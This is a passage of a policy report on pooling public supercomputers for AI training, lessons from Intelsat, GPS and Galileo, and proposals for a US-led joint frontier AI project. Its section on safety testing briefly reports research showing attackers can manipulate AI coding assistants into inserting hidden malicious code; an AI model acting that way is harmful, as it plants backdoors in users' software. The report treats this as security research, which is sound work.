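One solution is to synchronize less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. If they do this every 500 steps, the same 16-second exchange happens about every 83 minutes and wastes well under 1 percent of the time. In the original experiments, on models with at most 400 million weights, eight groups of chips matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. Later Google tests on models with up to 10 billion weights were encouraging, but frontier models are still far larger.

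Independent groups have since used similar methods over the internet. In May 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model that it trained on computers in many places. The company started with a finished model and improved its reasoning, which is easier to distribute because most of the computers only have to generate and check answers. In March 2026 a project called Templar reported Covenant-72B, which it trained from scratch on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Its team called this the largest run of its kind so far. By the usual estimate of six calculations per weight per token, the run took about 5 × 10^23 calculations, around 1/200 as many as a recent frontier model's final run.

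Large companies can do much more because they own the network. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023, and Microsoft has connected sites in Wisconsin and Georgia with dedicated fiber so both can run parts of the same job. Distance therefore doesn't rule out a frontier-scale run. But each company can reserve all of its sites at once and give them matching hardware, which would be difficult for a group of governments.

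### Could public machines train a shared model?

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that countries outside the United States and China already have enough talent and planned infrastructure for a joint effort. It compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Writing a book costs the same however many people read it, so it makes sense for countries to share the cost of training and then run the finished model separately. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that IBM and Meta founded in 2023, has a related project, Tapestry, in which participants would contribute to a shared model from their own computing centers.

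According to the OECD.AI article, France's national supercomputing agency, GENCI, and the University of Bristol plan to collaborate on federated learning, in which each center trains a model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model. This lets a country contribute without exporting its data, an advantage for medical or government records. However, someone who sees the changes can sometimes reconstruct parts of the data.

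The public machines JUPITER, Isambard-AI and ABCI 3.0 have about 35,600 chips between them, all of the same Nvidia generation. The table assumes that each chip does 10^15 calculations a second at 40 percent efficiency, with no loss from linking the sites. The last column uses the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for training V3, its December 2024 model.

| Share of the machines' time | Frontier training run (10^26 calculations) | Training run the size of DeepSeek V3 |
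|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81 days | 3 days |
| 50% | 5 months | 7 days |
| 20% | 13 months | 16 days |
| 10% | 27 months | 33 days |

Twenty percent is a generous assumption, because Britain's latest open call offered all projects together 8 million chip-hours on Isambard-AI, about a sixth of what the machine can provide in a year. The largest possible award was 1.4 million hours, half of what DeepSeek used.

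Even at 20 percent, the thirteen months would cover only the final run. If the project needed experiments and failed attempts in the same proportion as frontier developers do, it would take over four years. If each of Korea's 13,000 chips did twice as much work as one of JUPITER's, adding them would cut the final run to about eight months, but the full project would still take more than two and a half years. By then the leading companies would probably be several generations ahead.

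Linking the machines also saves less time than the number of countries suggests. JUPITER has two-thirds of the 35,600 chips, so at a 20 percent share it could do the final run alone in 20 months. Adding Britain and Japan would save about seven months, but would require coordinating three operators and a network spanning two oceans. Britain also reserves the right to pause users for urgent national needs. A run that synchronizes rarely could continue for a while without the British machine in Bristol, but more slowly.

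The article's economic argument is sound, but it supports sharing the cost more than linking the machines, because governments could get the same benefit by jointly paying for one large site. Linking is politically attractive because each government keeps its own machine and no country has to host everything. The article also relied on having five gigafactories by 2027, but the EU now aims for mid-2028. Once one opens, the EU's share of that site would be enough for a 10^26 run without connecting machines in different countries.

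The last column of the table is more encouraging, as it shows that three public machines could train a model the size of DeepSeek V3 in about two weeks with a fifth of their time, or in a couple of months including experiments. V3 was close to the frontier when it came out, and a model of that size would still be useful for public services, science or less common languages. It would be far behind the best models of late 2026, though better methods might narrow the gap.

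An international team can also build a shared model on one country's machine. BigScience did this in 2022, when more than a thousand researchers from dozens of countries worked on BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion weights. They trained it in under four months on 384 chips of a single French public supercomputer.

### Research and safety testing

Linked machines work best for projects that fit on one machine or split into independent parts, as most academic research does. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* gives examples that include a model that helps plan treatment for cervical cancer and another that identifies crop pests. A federation would let research teams use whichever machine is free or has the right chips, and a country could meet demand in a busy month without buying more hardware.

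Safety testing also suits linked national computers. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR to show that an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. Another NAIRR project gives researchers access to the internal computations of large language models. A test like the Louisiana one can consist of thousands of separate trials, so a British center and a Japanese center could each run half without a fast link between them. Centers in different countries could also repeat each other's tests, which would make the results more credible to governments that distrust a single national laboratory.

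These tests are easiest to run on models whose weights anyone can download. For the most capable closed models, researchers are limited to the access the developer gives them, however much computing time they have.

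## What Intelsat, GPS and Galileo show about sharing infrastructure with a dominant partner

In the early 1960s, America's allies depended on American companies for satellite technology, much as researchers now depend on the developers of closed AI models. Intelsat, an international body founded in 1964, gave allies part-ownership of a communications system managed by an American company, and votes in how it was run. The Global Positioning System (GPS) later gave them free navigation signals but no vote. European states then spent about €10 billion on their own navigation system, Galileo. Allies gained the most influence in Intelsat, largely because an international phone call needs a station at both ends and the United States could not build a global system alone. AI compute gives allies less such leverage.

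### Owners, users and an American manager

Governments signed one agreement in August 1964, and their telephone operators signed a second, commercial one. Most of the operators were state agencies, but the American one was COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created in 1962. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) put the cost of the first system at $200 million, about $2 billion in today's money. Each member paid a percentage of this, called its quota, and owned the same percentage of the satellites. Britain's quota of 8.4 percent came to $16.8 million. Members also paid for the circuits they used. These charges covered running costs and repaid members' investments with a return, in proportion to their quotas, so a country that used less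 than its share could earn money from the heavier users. Each country kept control of its own earth stations, the large antennas that linked the satellites to its telephone network.

As the system's manager, COMSAT recommended which satellites to buy, chose contractors and operated the satellites, but the members' committee had to approve contracts above $500,000. Pelton (2025) recalls in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* that a COMSAT vice president, John Johnson, also chaired that committee. Pelton worked for both COMSAT and Intelsat and reported to Johnson.

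Contracts went to the best bid. If bids were equally good, the committee and COMSAT tried to spread the work among members in proportion to their quotas. This tie-break did little for European industry at first, because American firms such as Hughes Aircraft usually had the better satellite. Members could use inventions from Intelsat contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own system. These rights didn't cover rockets, so a European company could learn something about building satellites but nothing about launching them.

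Intelsat expanded international telephone capacity quickly. It launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965. The satellite could carry 240 calls across the Atlantic, more than all the existing undersea cables there. By 1969 the system covered every inhabited continent. The yearly charge for a circuit fell from $64,000 to about $10,000 by the early 1980s. Many of the national monopolies that owned Intelsat kept their own prices high, so telephone customers saw less of this saving than they might have.

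### Who could outvote whom

Each member's number of votes equaled its quota. A simple majority decided ordinary matters, so COMSAT could settle them alone if enough other members attended to make a quorum.

Fourteen kinds of decision needed more support, including the choice of satellite, the budget, the charges and any large contract. The votes in favor had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 percentage points. The United States, represented by COMSAT, started with 61 percent, so a proposal needed 73.5 percent. COMSAT therefore needed about a third of the other members' 39 percent to pass a proposal, and they could not pass one without COMSAT.

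The European founders held 30.5 percent, and Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5. COMSAT needed 12.5 points of support from other members, so at least 4 had to come from Europe. If the committee had not agreed after 60 days, however, the requirement fell to 8.5 points for some decisions about the first satellites, including budgets, contracts and launches, and Canada, Australia and Japan could supply exactly that. A united Europe could therefore delay the first global system by two months but could not stop it. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which proposes Intelsat as a model for a joint project to build human-level AI, the United States had insisted on including those three countries in the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans.

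New members diluted everyone's votes, but the combined quotas of all newcomers could not exceed 17 percent. If they took the full 17 at once, the founders would keep 83 percent of what they had:

*US share after dilution = 61 × 0.83 = 50.6 percent*

| | At the start | After the largest possible dilution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Other founders | 39.0 | 32.4 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |
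| Votes needed for an important decision | 73.5 | 63.1 |
| Votes needed on some of these after 60 days | 69.5 | 59.1 |

This is the lowest the American share could go. If countries joined one at a time, later members would also dilute the shares of earlier ones, and the United States would end up with as much as 51.5 percent.

The annex to the 1964 agreement lists the American quota as 61.0 percent, and the quotas of all nineteen founders add up to 100 only with that number. Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1 percent, which is probably a slip. That figure is also inconsistent with the guaranteed minimum of 50.5 percent that Forethought gives, because 60.1 × 0.83 is 49.9.

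Under the 1964 rules, if COMSAT's share had been 49.9 percent, the other members could have outvoted it on ordinary matters, but only if they all agreed. COMSAT would still have had a veto on the important decisions. The others could have reached the margin required for those decisions without COMSAT only if its share had fallen to 43.75 percent or less.

In practice the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. That may be weak evidence that the allies were content, since a member that expects to lose has little reason to force a vote. Pelton describes one heated argument, over a satellite that NASA wanted for communications with its ships during crewed missions. The Swiss representative, Reinhold Steiner, objected that it would delay a much larger satellite that more European countries could use. The committee bought NASA's satellite first. Pelton remembers a rule that three other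 members had to agree with COMSAT, but the 1964 agreement required only a certain number of votes. A similar rule came in with the next agreement.

### The 1973 settlement

The 1964 terms were explicitly temporary. Between 1969 and 1971, members negotiated a permanent agreement, which took effect in February 1973. That agreement, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), capped each member of the new board at 40 percent of the votes, however much its country used the system, and divided any excess equally among the other members.

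A major decision now needed the support of either at least four board members who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the members, whatever their share of the votes. With 40 percent of the votes, COMSAT could still block the first route, but it needed three allies on the board to block the second. It also lost its job as manager, though it kept a contract for technical work until early 1979, after which an international staff under a director general took over.

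The United States could have stalled instead of agreeing to this. The 1964 agreement required it to call a conference on permanent terms, but the old terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them. According to Forethought, the United States agreed because it had already got most of what it wanted. In the early 1960s the US government was in a hurry to beat the Soviet Union at something in space, and it wanted satellites in high orbits that could reach developing countries. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, was planning a different system that would mainly have served rich countries. Control over the first few years was enough for the government to settle the design. American negotiators expected to make concessions later in return for that control, and they tried to make the temporary period as long as possible.

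The Americans also needed the other members' cooperation. Foreign governments decided whether an earth station could operate on their territory, and they had equal votes in the body that allocates radio frequencies. In 1964 European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they lacked the technology. By the early 1970s, France and Germany were building a communications satellite together, so the threat had become more believable.

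Finally, the loss of votes was smaller than it looks, because votes depended on use and the rest of the world was making more calls. By 1999 the American share was only about 22 percent (Katkin 2005, *Communication Breakdown*). Weighted voting also suited the larger European countries, which would have had less influence if every state had one vote. British officials explicitly looked to the International Monetary Fund as a model (Slotten 2015, *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System*).

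### Regional rivals and privatization

Intelsat's founders wanted a single global system. The 1973 agreement kept that aim but let members set up separate international systems after consulting the others. Those members would consider whether a new system would cause "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. Katkin thinks Intelsat probably could not have stopped a determined member. Western Europe's Eutelsat won approval in 1979, and regional systems for Southeast Asia and the Arab countries soon followed.

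Europe also needed its own rockets. The US government would launch the Franco-German satellite Symphonie only if it did not compete with Intelsat. ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* says this condition prompted Europe to develop the Ariane rocket, which ministers from ten countries approved in July 1973. As a rocket company, ArianeGroup has an interest in this account, but historians generally agree that American launch policy influenced the decision. Intelsat later awarded launch contracts to Ariane.

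The United States did more than Europe to end the shared system. In November 1984 President Reagan decided that competing international satellites were in the national interest. Intelsat's 108 other members all supported a resolution urging members not to take part in such systems across the Atlantic. American regulators authorized the competing systems anyway, and the company PanAmSat launched its first satellite in 1988. The other members' votes in Intelsat could not prevent the United States from supporting a competitor.

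Fiber-optic cables then took much of the remaining telephone business. By 1996 they carried three times as much ordinary international phone traffic to and from the United States as satellites did, not counting Canada and Mexico. Intelsat's managers wanted to escape a structure in which more than 140 countries had to negotiate decisions. In 2000 Congress passed a law requiring privatization. Intelsat transferred its satellites to a private company in 2001, and investors bought the company for $5 billion in 2005. A small treaty organization remained to ensure that poor countries kept their service.

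### GPS, a free signal without a vote

The US military built GPS for its own use. It launched the first satellite in 1978 and completed the system in 1995. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised to let civilians use the signals for free. The US government has paid for and run the satellites ever since.

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites and sends nothing back. Another million users cost the US government nothing, and the satellites cannot identify them. Allied countries therefore got a valuable service for the price of the receivers.

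Allies that relied on GPS had no say in the accuracy of its civilian signal. Until May 2000, the US military deliberately added errors that limited this accuracy to about 100 meters. American forces, and allied forces with the right decryption keys, received an accurate signal. Civilian accuracy improved about tenfold when President Clinton ended the practice. By then the military was confident that it could jam the signal in a particular region. Allies had no vote on Clinton's decision and no contract that would prevent a later president from reversing it.

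Europeans' main protection was that Americans used the same GPS signal. The errors added to it had affected a pilot in Ohio as much as one in France. As airlines, phone networks and banks came to rely on GPS, a general shutdown would have done enormous damage in the United States. Local jamming was a more realistic danger, most likely in a war zone, where European governments might disagree with Washington.

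### Why Europe built Galileo

In 1999 the European Commission proposed a civilian navigation system that Europe would control. Its supporters did not want European transport and power networks to depend on a foreign military, and they hoped European companies would win more of the growing market for receivers. The practical case weakened in 2000, when the United States stopped adding deliberate errors to the civilian GPS signal and GPS suddenly became much better. But the United States still controlled GPS, and EU transport ministers approved Galileo in March 2002.

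American officials said that Europe did not need a second system when GPS was free. Their more serious objection was that the EU planned to put Galileo's secure government signal on frequencies that overlapped with a new signal for American forces. If an enemy used Galileo in a war, the United States could not jam it without also jamming its own troops' signal. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, wrote to NATO defense ministers about the problem in December 2001.

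The two sides settled this in an agreement in June 2004. The EU changed its signals so that they no longer overlapped with the American military signal, and both sides adopted a common design for a civilian signal. Phones can now combine the two systems to get a better position than either would give alone. The United States accepted Galileo and kept the ability to jam it locally. Europe had to compromise on signal design, but it was going to own Galileo, and nobody had offered it comparable influence over GPS.

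Building an independent system was expensive and slow. The EU originally expected Galileo to cost a little over €3 billion and to begin service in 2008. Private companies were supposed to pay two-thirds of the cost of putting the full set of satellites into orbit, but they could not agree with governments or each other about who would bear the risks. It was also hard to find customers for a signal that competed with GPS, which was free. The plan collapsed in 2007 and the EU took over the whole cost. The first services began in December 2016, eight years late, and the project had cost about €10 billion by 2020.

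The EU's plan for AI gigafactories relies on private investors to the same extent. These investors would be able to sell computing time, which has a market price, but if they hesitate, European governments may again have to choose between paying for everything and building less.

### Britain loses the secure service

Galileo's secure signal, the Public Regulated Service, is for governments, armed forces and emergency services. It resists jamming better than the open signal, and only users with the right keys can read it. EU members are entitled to use it, but other countries need a special agreement. Britain helped write these rules when it was an EU member.

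Britain had paid around £1.2 billion toward Galileo, and British engineers had built important parts of the satellites. After the country voted to leave the EU, the European Commission began excluding British companies from the most sensitive work. The EU offered Britain a way to apply to use the secure signal, but no role in developing it. The British government considered that too little for a system its armed forces would rely on. In late 2018 it gave up on the secure service, though British phones still use Galileo's open signal. The government set aside £92 million to study a British alternative, which would have cost several billion pounds, and dropped the idea in 2020.

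The EU was the dominant partner in this case, and it treated a close ally much as the United States had treated Europe over GPS. Britain's past payments gave it no continuing right to the secure service. Any shared AI system that restricts its most sensitive part to members carries the same risk, unless the founding agreement says what a departing member can keep.

### Four differences behind the bargains

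Intelsat, GPS and Galileo gave partners very different terms, even though all three depended on expensive satellite technology. The table compares them and frontier AI compute on the points that seem to best explain those differences.

| | Intelsat in 1964 | GPS | Galileo | AI compute in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival options | Undersea cables, but no other satellite system | None that allies could rely on before Galileo | GPS, free of charge | American clouds or much smaller public machines |
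| Cost of entry | About $2 billion in today's money for the first system, shared by 19 members | The price of a receiver | About €10 billion by 2020 | $500 billion over four years for the joint laboratory Leicht proposes |
| Can the operator deny use? | The members' committee approved stations and could act against members that did not pay | Yes, by jamming a region or degrading the signal for all civilians | Yes for the secure signal, by withholding keys | Yes, one customer or country at a time |
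| Military value | Limited, because armed forces had separate satellites | Central | High for the secure signal | High, and hard to separate from civilian use |

Rival options mattered in every case, though they took years and a lot of money to develop. Europe got a small role in Intelsat in 1964, when it had no satellites to bargain with, and a larger one in 1973, after it had begun building some. The EU got a formal agreement with Washington on signals because of Galileo. But an ally that builds a rival system only to improve its bargaining position could spend more than the better terms are worth.

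Military value made governments less willing to share. The United States could share control of Intelsat, a telephone system, because its armed forces had their own satellites for sensitive traffic. It never offered to share control of GPS, which guides American weapons. The EU made the same distinction within Galileo, where anyone can use the open signal but outsiders need permission to use the secure one.

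### How well AI compute fits each case

A shared AI cluster is most like an Intelsat satellite, because both are expensive, have limited capacity, and let the operator measure what each member uses. Members could pay by quota, buy chip-hours at a common price and vote according to their use, with a cap on the largest user's vote. EuroHPC already weights some votes by what each state has paid for a machine.

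The politics are less similar, because an American company can train a model in Texas and sell it in Japan without a Japanese partner. Forethought argues that the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, since it needs chips from TSMC in Taiwan and chipmaking machines from ASML in the Netherlands. That is true, but allies would find this dependence harder to use as leverage. A European telephone agency could refuse to connect to Intelsat and still send its calls by cable. To use ASML as leverage, the Dutch government would have to threaten the sales of its own most valuable company.

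The projects also differ in cost. In today's money, Intelsat's founders expected to spend about as much on their whole first system as Canada alone has committed to sovereign AI infrastructure, while Leicht's laboratory would cost around 250 times more. Just as important, military and civilian uses are harder to separate in AI. An army can put its secret messages on a separate satellite, but the same AI model that helps a company fix its software may help a military find weaknesses in an enemy's. The United States would therefore be giving its partners votes on something closer to GPS than to a telephone network.

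Allied countries that rent American AI services are in roughly the same position as GPS users before 2000. The service is very good, but Washington can change it without asking them, as it did when it shut down Fable 5 in June 2026. But they have less protection than GPS users had. The US military could not degrade the civilian signal for everyone in France without also degrading it for Americans, whereas a cloud company can close one foreign customer's account and keep serving the rest.

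AI compute cannot be free in the way GPS is, because every answer from an AI model uses chips and electricity that somebody else could have used, while another GPS receiver costs the satellite operator nothing. Models with downloadable weights are closer to GPS, since copying them costs almost nothing and the developer cannot degrade a copy that someone already has, but running them still takes chips.

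Galileo is the most encouraging precedent for an independent European system, but an AI project would be less able to withstand delays. Galileo was still useful when it arrived eight years late, in 2016, because finding a position on a map was the same task as in 2008. A frontier AI laboratory that opened even two years late would already be behind. The laboratory would also depend on American chips, a more serious dependence than Galileo's in 2024, when the EU paid the American company SpaceX to launch some of its satellites because the new Ariane rocket was late.

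The timing of the Intelsat bargain would be the hardest part to repeat. European governments accepted a weak position in 1964 partly because everyone expected the American lead to shrink, giving them more bargaining power when talks on a permanent agreement began. In AI compute, by contrast, the American share is growing and Europe's is shrinking. Forethought accepts that Washington may be less willing to trade away later control if its lead is growing.

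A promise to renegotiate in five years would therefore be worth less to allies now than it was to Europe in 1964. Allies would also need the old terms to expire on a fixed date, because otherwise the partner that prefers those terms could keep them by delaying the talks.

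## Proposals for a joint frontier AI project led by the United States

There are four detailed proposals for bringing allies into a frontier AI project that the United States would lead or host. In the first, Washington would consult its allies but make the decisions itself. The second, an AI version of Intelsat, would let allies block specified major decisions. The third leaves the voting rules open, and the fourth gives foreigners a say only through the shares they buy. The US government does not appear to have responded to any of them, and its actions in 2026 make shared control look unlikely.

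Belfield (2024) proposed a partnership of the US government, allied governments and Western technology companies in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which is dated September 2024 and was posted online in July 2025. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and published by Forethought, sets out the Intelsat version. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. Around the start of the second Trump administration, after leaving OpenAI, Brundage sketched his version of a "CERN for AI" in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested Open Global Investment in 2025, and Algon's *Open Global Investment* (2025) compares it with rival models.

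| | Allied partnership (Belfield) | Intelsat-style project (MacAskill) | CERN for AI (Brundage) | Open Global Investment (Bostrom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | US, UK, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, some EU states | Nine founding democracies; others can buy in | US and close allies first, eventually every country | None; anyone can buy shares |
| Funding | Governments, technology companies and large investors | Members buy equity | Companies and states contribute compute and staff step by step | Private and public investors |
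| Votes | US decides; allies are consulted | By equity, 52% for the US | Undecided | By number and class of shares |
| Site | United States | Half in the US, half in other founding countries | One site or several | Wherever the companies build |
| Role of companies | Partners and contractors | Contractors and non-voting investors | Participants that gradually combine their work | They run the projects |
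| Outsiders | China stays out | Benefits if they give up frontier training, otherwise no AI trade | Access to models, often weaker versions | They can invest, even from rival states |

### An allied partnership under American direction

Belfield starts with the cost of training. If trends continue, he expects training runs of about 10^29 calculations to be possible by 2030, a thousand times the size of a recent frontier run. A data center for such a run would need tens of millions of H100-class chips and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company could pay.

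His partnership would begin with a pilot. Members would order the next generation of chips in advance, because other buyers would already have taken the current one. The companies would help build a cluster in the United States and train a model on it. If that worked, members would decide every year or two whether to pay for a bigger cluster. Later, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else until the next generation came out. Private developers could then join the partnership or build smaller models outside it. In the last phase, the partnership would make monitoring agreements with rivals such as China.

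Belfield ranks this plan against a private project and a purely national one on seven properties, with 1 as the best.

| Property | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate (widely accepted as fair) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure (hard to steal from) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe (tested thoroughly before use) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial (no harmful race) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful (low risk of conflict) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
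| Not prone to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project ranks first on five of the seven criteria. These rankings are one researcher's judgments, and he says he means to contribute to the debate, not settle it. Two of the first places, for being non-adversarial and for being peaceful, depend largely on the same claim, that rivals would find a joint project less threatening. Feasibility also deserves more weight than the other criteria, because a project that never starts has none of the other six benefits.

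The decision-making arrangement further weakens the ranking. Belfield thinks an allied project would be harder to misuse partly because it would have several decision-makers. But he expects the US government to make the final decisions, because any voting system would risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. His model is the F-35 fighter program, in which partner countries' contributions affect their contracts and order of access, and the United States comes first.

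He replies that allies would negotiate terms before joining and could leave if they disagreed with a decision. But threatening to leave would carry little weight once the cluster was in the United States and the partnership had priority access to the best chips, because a country that left could lose access to the cluster and the chips.

### What allies could block in the Intelsat-style project

MacAskill's design would give allies votes. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip industry. Taiwan matters even more to that industry, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

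The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries in good standing, half of it in equal shares and half by population. Later members could buy the remaining 23 percent, and companies could buy some of it as non-voting shares.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which is six of the nine. The United States would therefore need five of the other eight founders, and any four of them could block a major decision. The draft treaty lists the major decisions, and all others, including those in the last three rows below, would be ordinary by default.

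| Decision | Could the US make it alone? | Could four allied founders block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI company gets the contract | No | Yes |
| Limits on the values and goals built into the AI | No | Yes |
| When to deploy a model or publish its weights | No | Yes |
| Excluding a would-be member, punishing violations, amending the treaty | No | Yes |
| When to start a training run, within an agreed safety policy | Yes | No |
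| Budgets and chip orders | Yes | No |
| Permission for a large training run outside the project | Yes | No |

The allies could therefore block the deployment of a finished model, but they could not stop the United States from having it trained. They also could not approve anything that the United States opposed.

Even this veto depends on a condition that is missing from the draft treaty, which requires two-thirds of the votes but not the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Without that condition, the allied founders' 15 percent could not block anything by itself. The United States might not need any partner at all. Suppose companies bought the whole 23 percent and only voting shares counted:

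*US share of votes = 52 ÷ (100 − 23) = 67.5 percent*

That is just over two-thirds. The result would be the same at the start, before anyone had bought those shares. The omission is probably accidental, because the proposal elsewhere describes the rule as a meaningful constraint on American power. But an ally would have to make sure the final text included the condition.

Members would also accept a ban on frontier training outside the project. The draft bans runs above 10^27 calculations, about ten times a recent frontier run, unless the project gives permission and checks that the model could not do much to automate AI research. Because permission is an ordinary decision, the United States could allow an American company's run and refuse a Canadian company's.

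Countries that did not join but accepted the same limit would get a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Leaders of all the founding states would have access to off switches in the data centers, in case the United States tried to seize the project.

The treaty would be temporary, like Intelsat's first agreement. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. That deadline could fall years after the most important decisions have been made.

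### Joining in steps, or buying shares

Brundage wants participants to build security and trust before they pool their most advanced work. They would first develop chips and data centers that could resist theft by the most capable states. Next they would share safety research and agree on how to build stronger models safely. They would combine computing power and technical secrets to train those models only after these steps.

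Companies and countries could join in small steps. One company might commit 1 percent of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3 percent. Commitments could also be conditional, so nobody has to act until enough others have signed.

Brundage wants the United States to lead from the beginning, but he leaves open how members would vote and who could sell the results. He suggests requiring wider approval for the most serious decisions. He also suggests choosing some decision-makers at random, partly so that a country with a secret project could not use its votes to slow the joint one. His plan is easier to start than a treaty organization, but an ally that joined at the security stage would not know what it would eventually get.

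Bostrom proposes that AI companies remain businesses under the laws of their home country, most likely the United States, with no new body created. Foreign citizens, pension funds and governments would buy shares in them, and the US government would promise not to nationalize the companies or force foreigners to sell their shares. Algon estimates that this would take months to set up, compared with years for an intergovernmental project, and would not need massive public funding.

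The shares might not give allies much control. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of shares that carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 99 percent of a company's shares were in the lowest class and 1 percent in the highest, the owners of that 1 percent would have 91 percent of the votes. He would prefer to spread votes widely, but a company's founders and the US government would have reasons to resist. The United States can also block or restrict foreign stakes on security grounds.

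Critics doubt that governments would keep a promise not to seize companies this valuable. Bostrom replies that strong foreign demand for American bonds shows that investors still trust the United States to honor its financial commitments. The comparison is weak, though, because a government could pay all its bondholders on time and still seize an AI company.

### Would Washington share control it could keep?

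The first three designs assume that the United States would bring partners into a project it could attempt alone. The best evidence that it would is that it did so with Intelsat. According to Forethought's study of that case, the United States committed to a joint system without serious pressure from its partners, and it had ordered the first satellite before the allies signed. But it needed foreign ground stations, which have no equivalent in AI, so the argument for including partners in an AI project has to rest on other benefits.

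One of these is money. Belfield adds that borrowing might be cheaper if several governments shared the debt, because lenders would be spreading their risk. In the Intelsat-style project, however, the eight allied founders would pay only about 15 percent of the cost. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and 15 percent of that is $150 billion. The United States has already used tariffs to get larger pledges from Japan and South Korea without giving up any control, though those pledges are only partly for AI.

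Allies have more bargaining power in talent and chips. Their researchers might not want to help build AGI that the United States alone would control, and their governments could forbid them to. A joint project could also give the United States priority access to chips and encourage suppliers to expand. Without one, allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or start their own project.

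Forethought admits that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but argues that governments would act differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all their power to whoever built it. The same belief, however, would also make the American government want sole control more. Forethought also argues that the threats would not need to be very credible, because the United States would be giving up so little. But the less the United States gives up, the less the deal is worth to the allies.

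Belfield also argues that sharing would make the United States safer. An American leader would find it hard to plan a surprise attack with AI if allies and companies had to know about each training run. The partnership could also show China redacted safety-test results, but China might not be reassured, because the partnership would also be keeping the best chips from it. Brundage sees a serious possibility that both countries would take part if the early security work succeeded, but he acknowledges that he has not solved the problem of their rivalry.

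The leading American companies would also need a reason to take part. Belfield thinks nationalizing them would cost trillions of dollars or provoke long legal fights, so the partnership he proposes would let them profit. Forethought proposes paying one or more companies to carry out training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Brundage thinks some might join to avoid being nationalized or regulated out of existence. But the companies can reasonably prefer to stay independent while investors keep paying for their data centers.

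More partners would also mean more people who could leak secrets. Belfield recalls Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. He proposes keeping the cluster in the United States under the protection of American security agencies, and points out that Washington already shares very sensitive intelligence with the Five Eyes. Strict security, with its background checks, travel limits and windowless offices, would put off some of the best researchers. Forethought's plan to put half the computing power abroad would give allies more protection against an American takeover, but it would also create more sites to guard.

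Finally, a single dominant project would concentrate power. Supporters see an advantage in this because a project with a long lead could slow down for safety without a competitor overtaking it. Belfield concedes that his plan might reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one, but replies that power over AI is already heavily concentrated. Brundage would keep the machines together and spread control over them among many parties. This is a good answer in principle, but he has not yet worked out the voting rules it would need.

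### What the US government did in 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration launched Pax Silica, its own framework for working with allies on AI, to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and AI models. About two dozen countries had joined by August 2026. At a Pax Silica summit in June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, rejected a global framework for governing AI, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He also argued against countries trying to build every layer of the technology at home. The partnerships he described would rely on entrepreneurs, researchers and private investment, though he did not rule out a joint project among allies.

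Pax Silica is not binding. Its members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The report describes a draft American letter warning 35 countries that they could not also join China's rival organization. Washington was asking these countries for loyalty much like a founding member's, but there is no sign that it was offering them votes in return.

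In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Three days later, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's testers got them. The White House's position is probably the clearest evidence against the central premise of these proposals, because MacAskill's design would give Britain a vote on when to deploy a model, and the White House did not want Britain even to test one before an American review.

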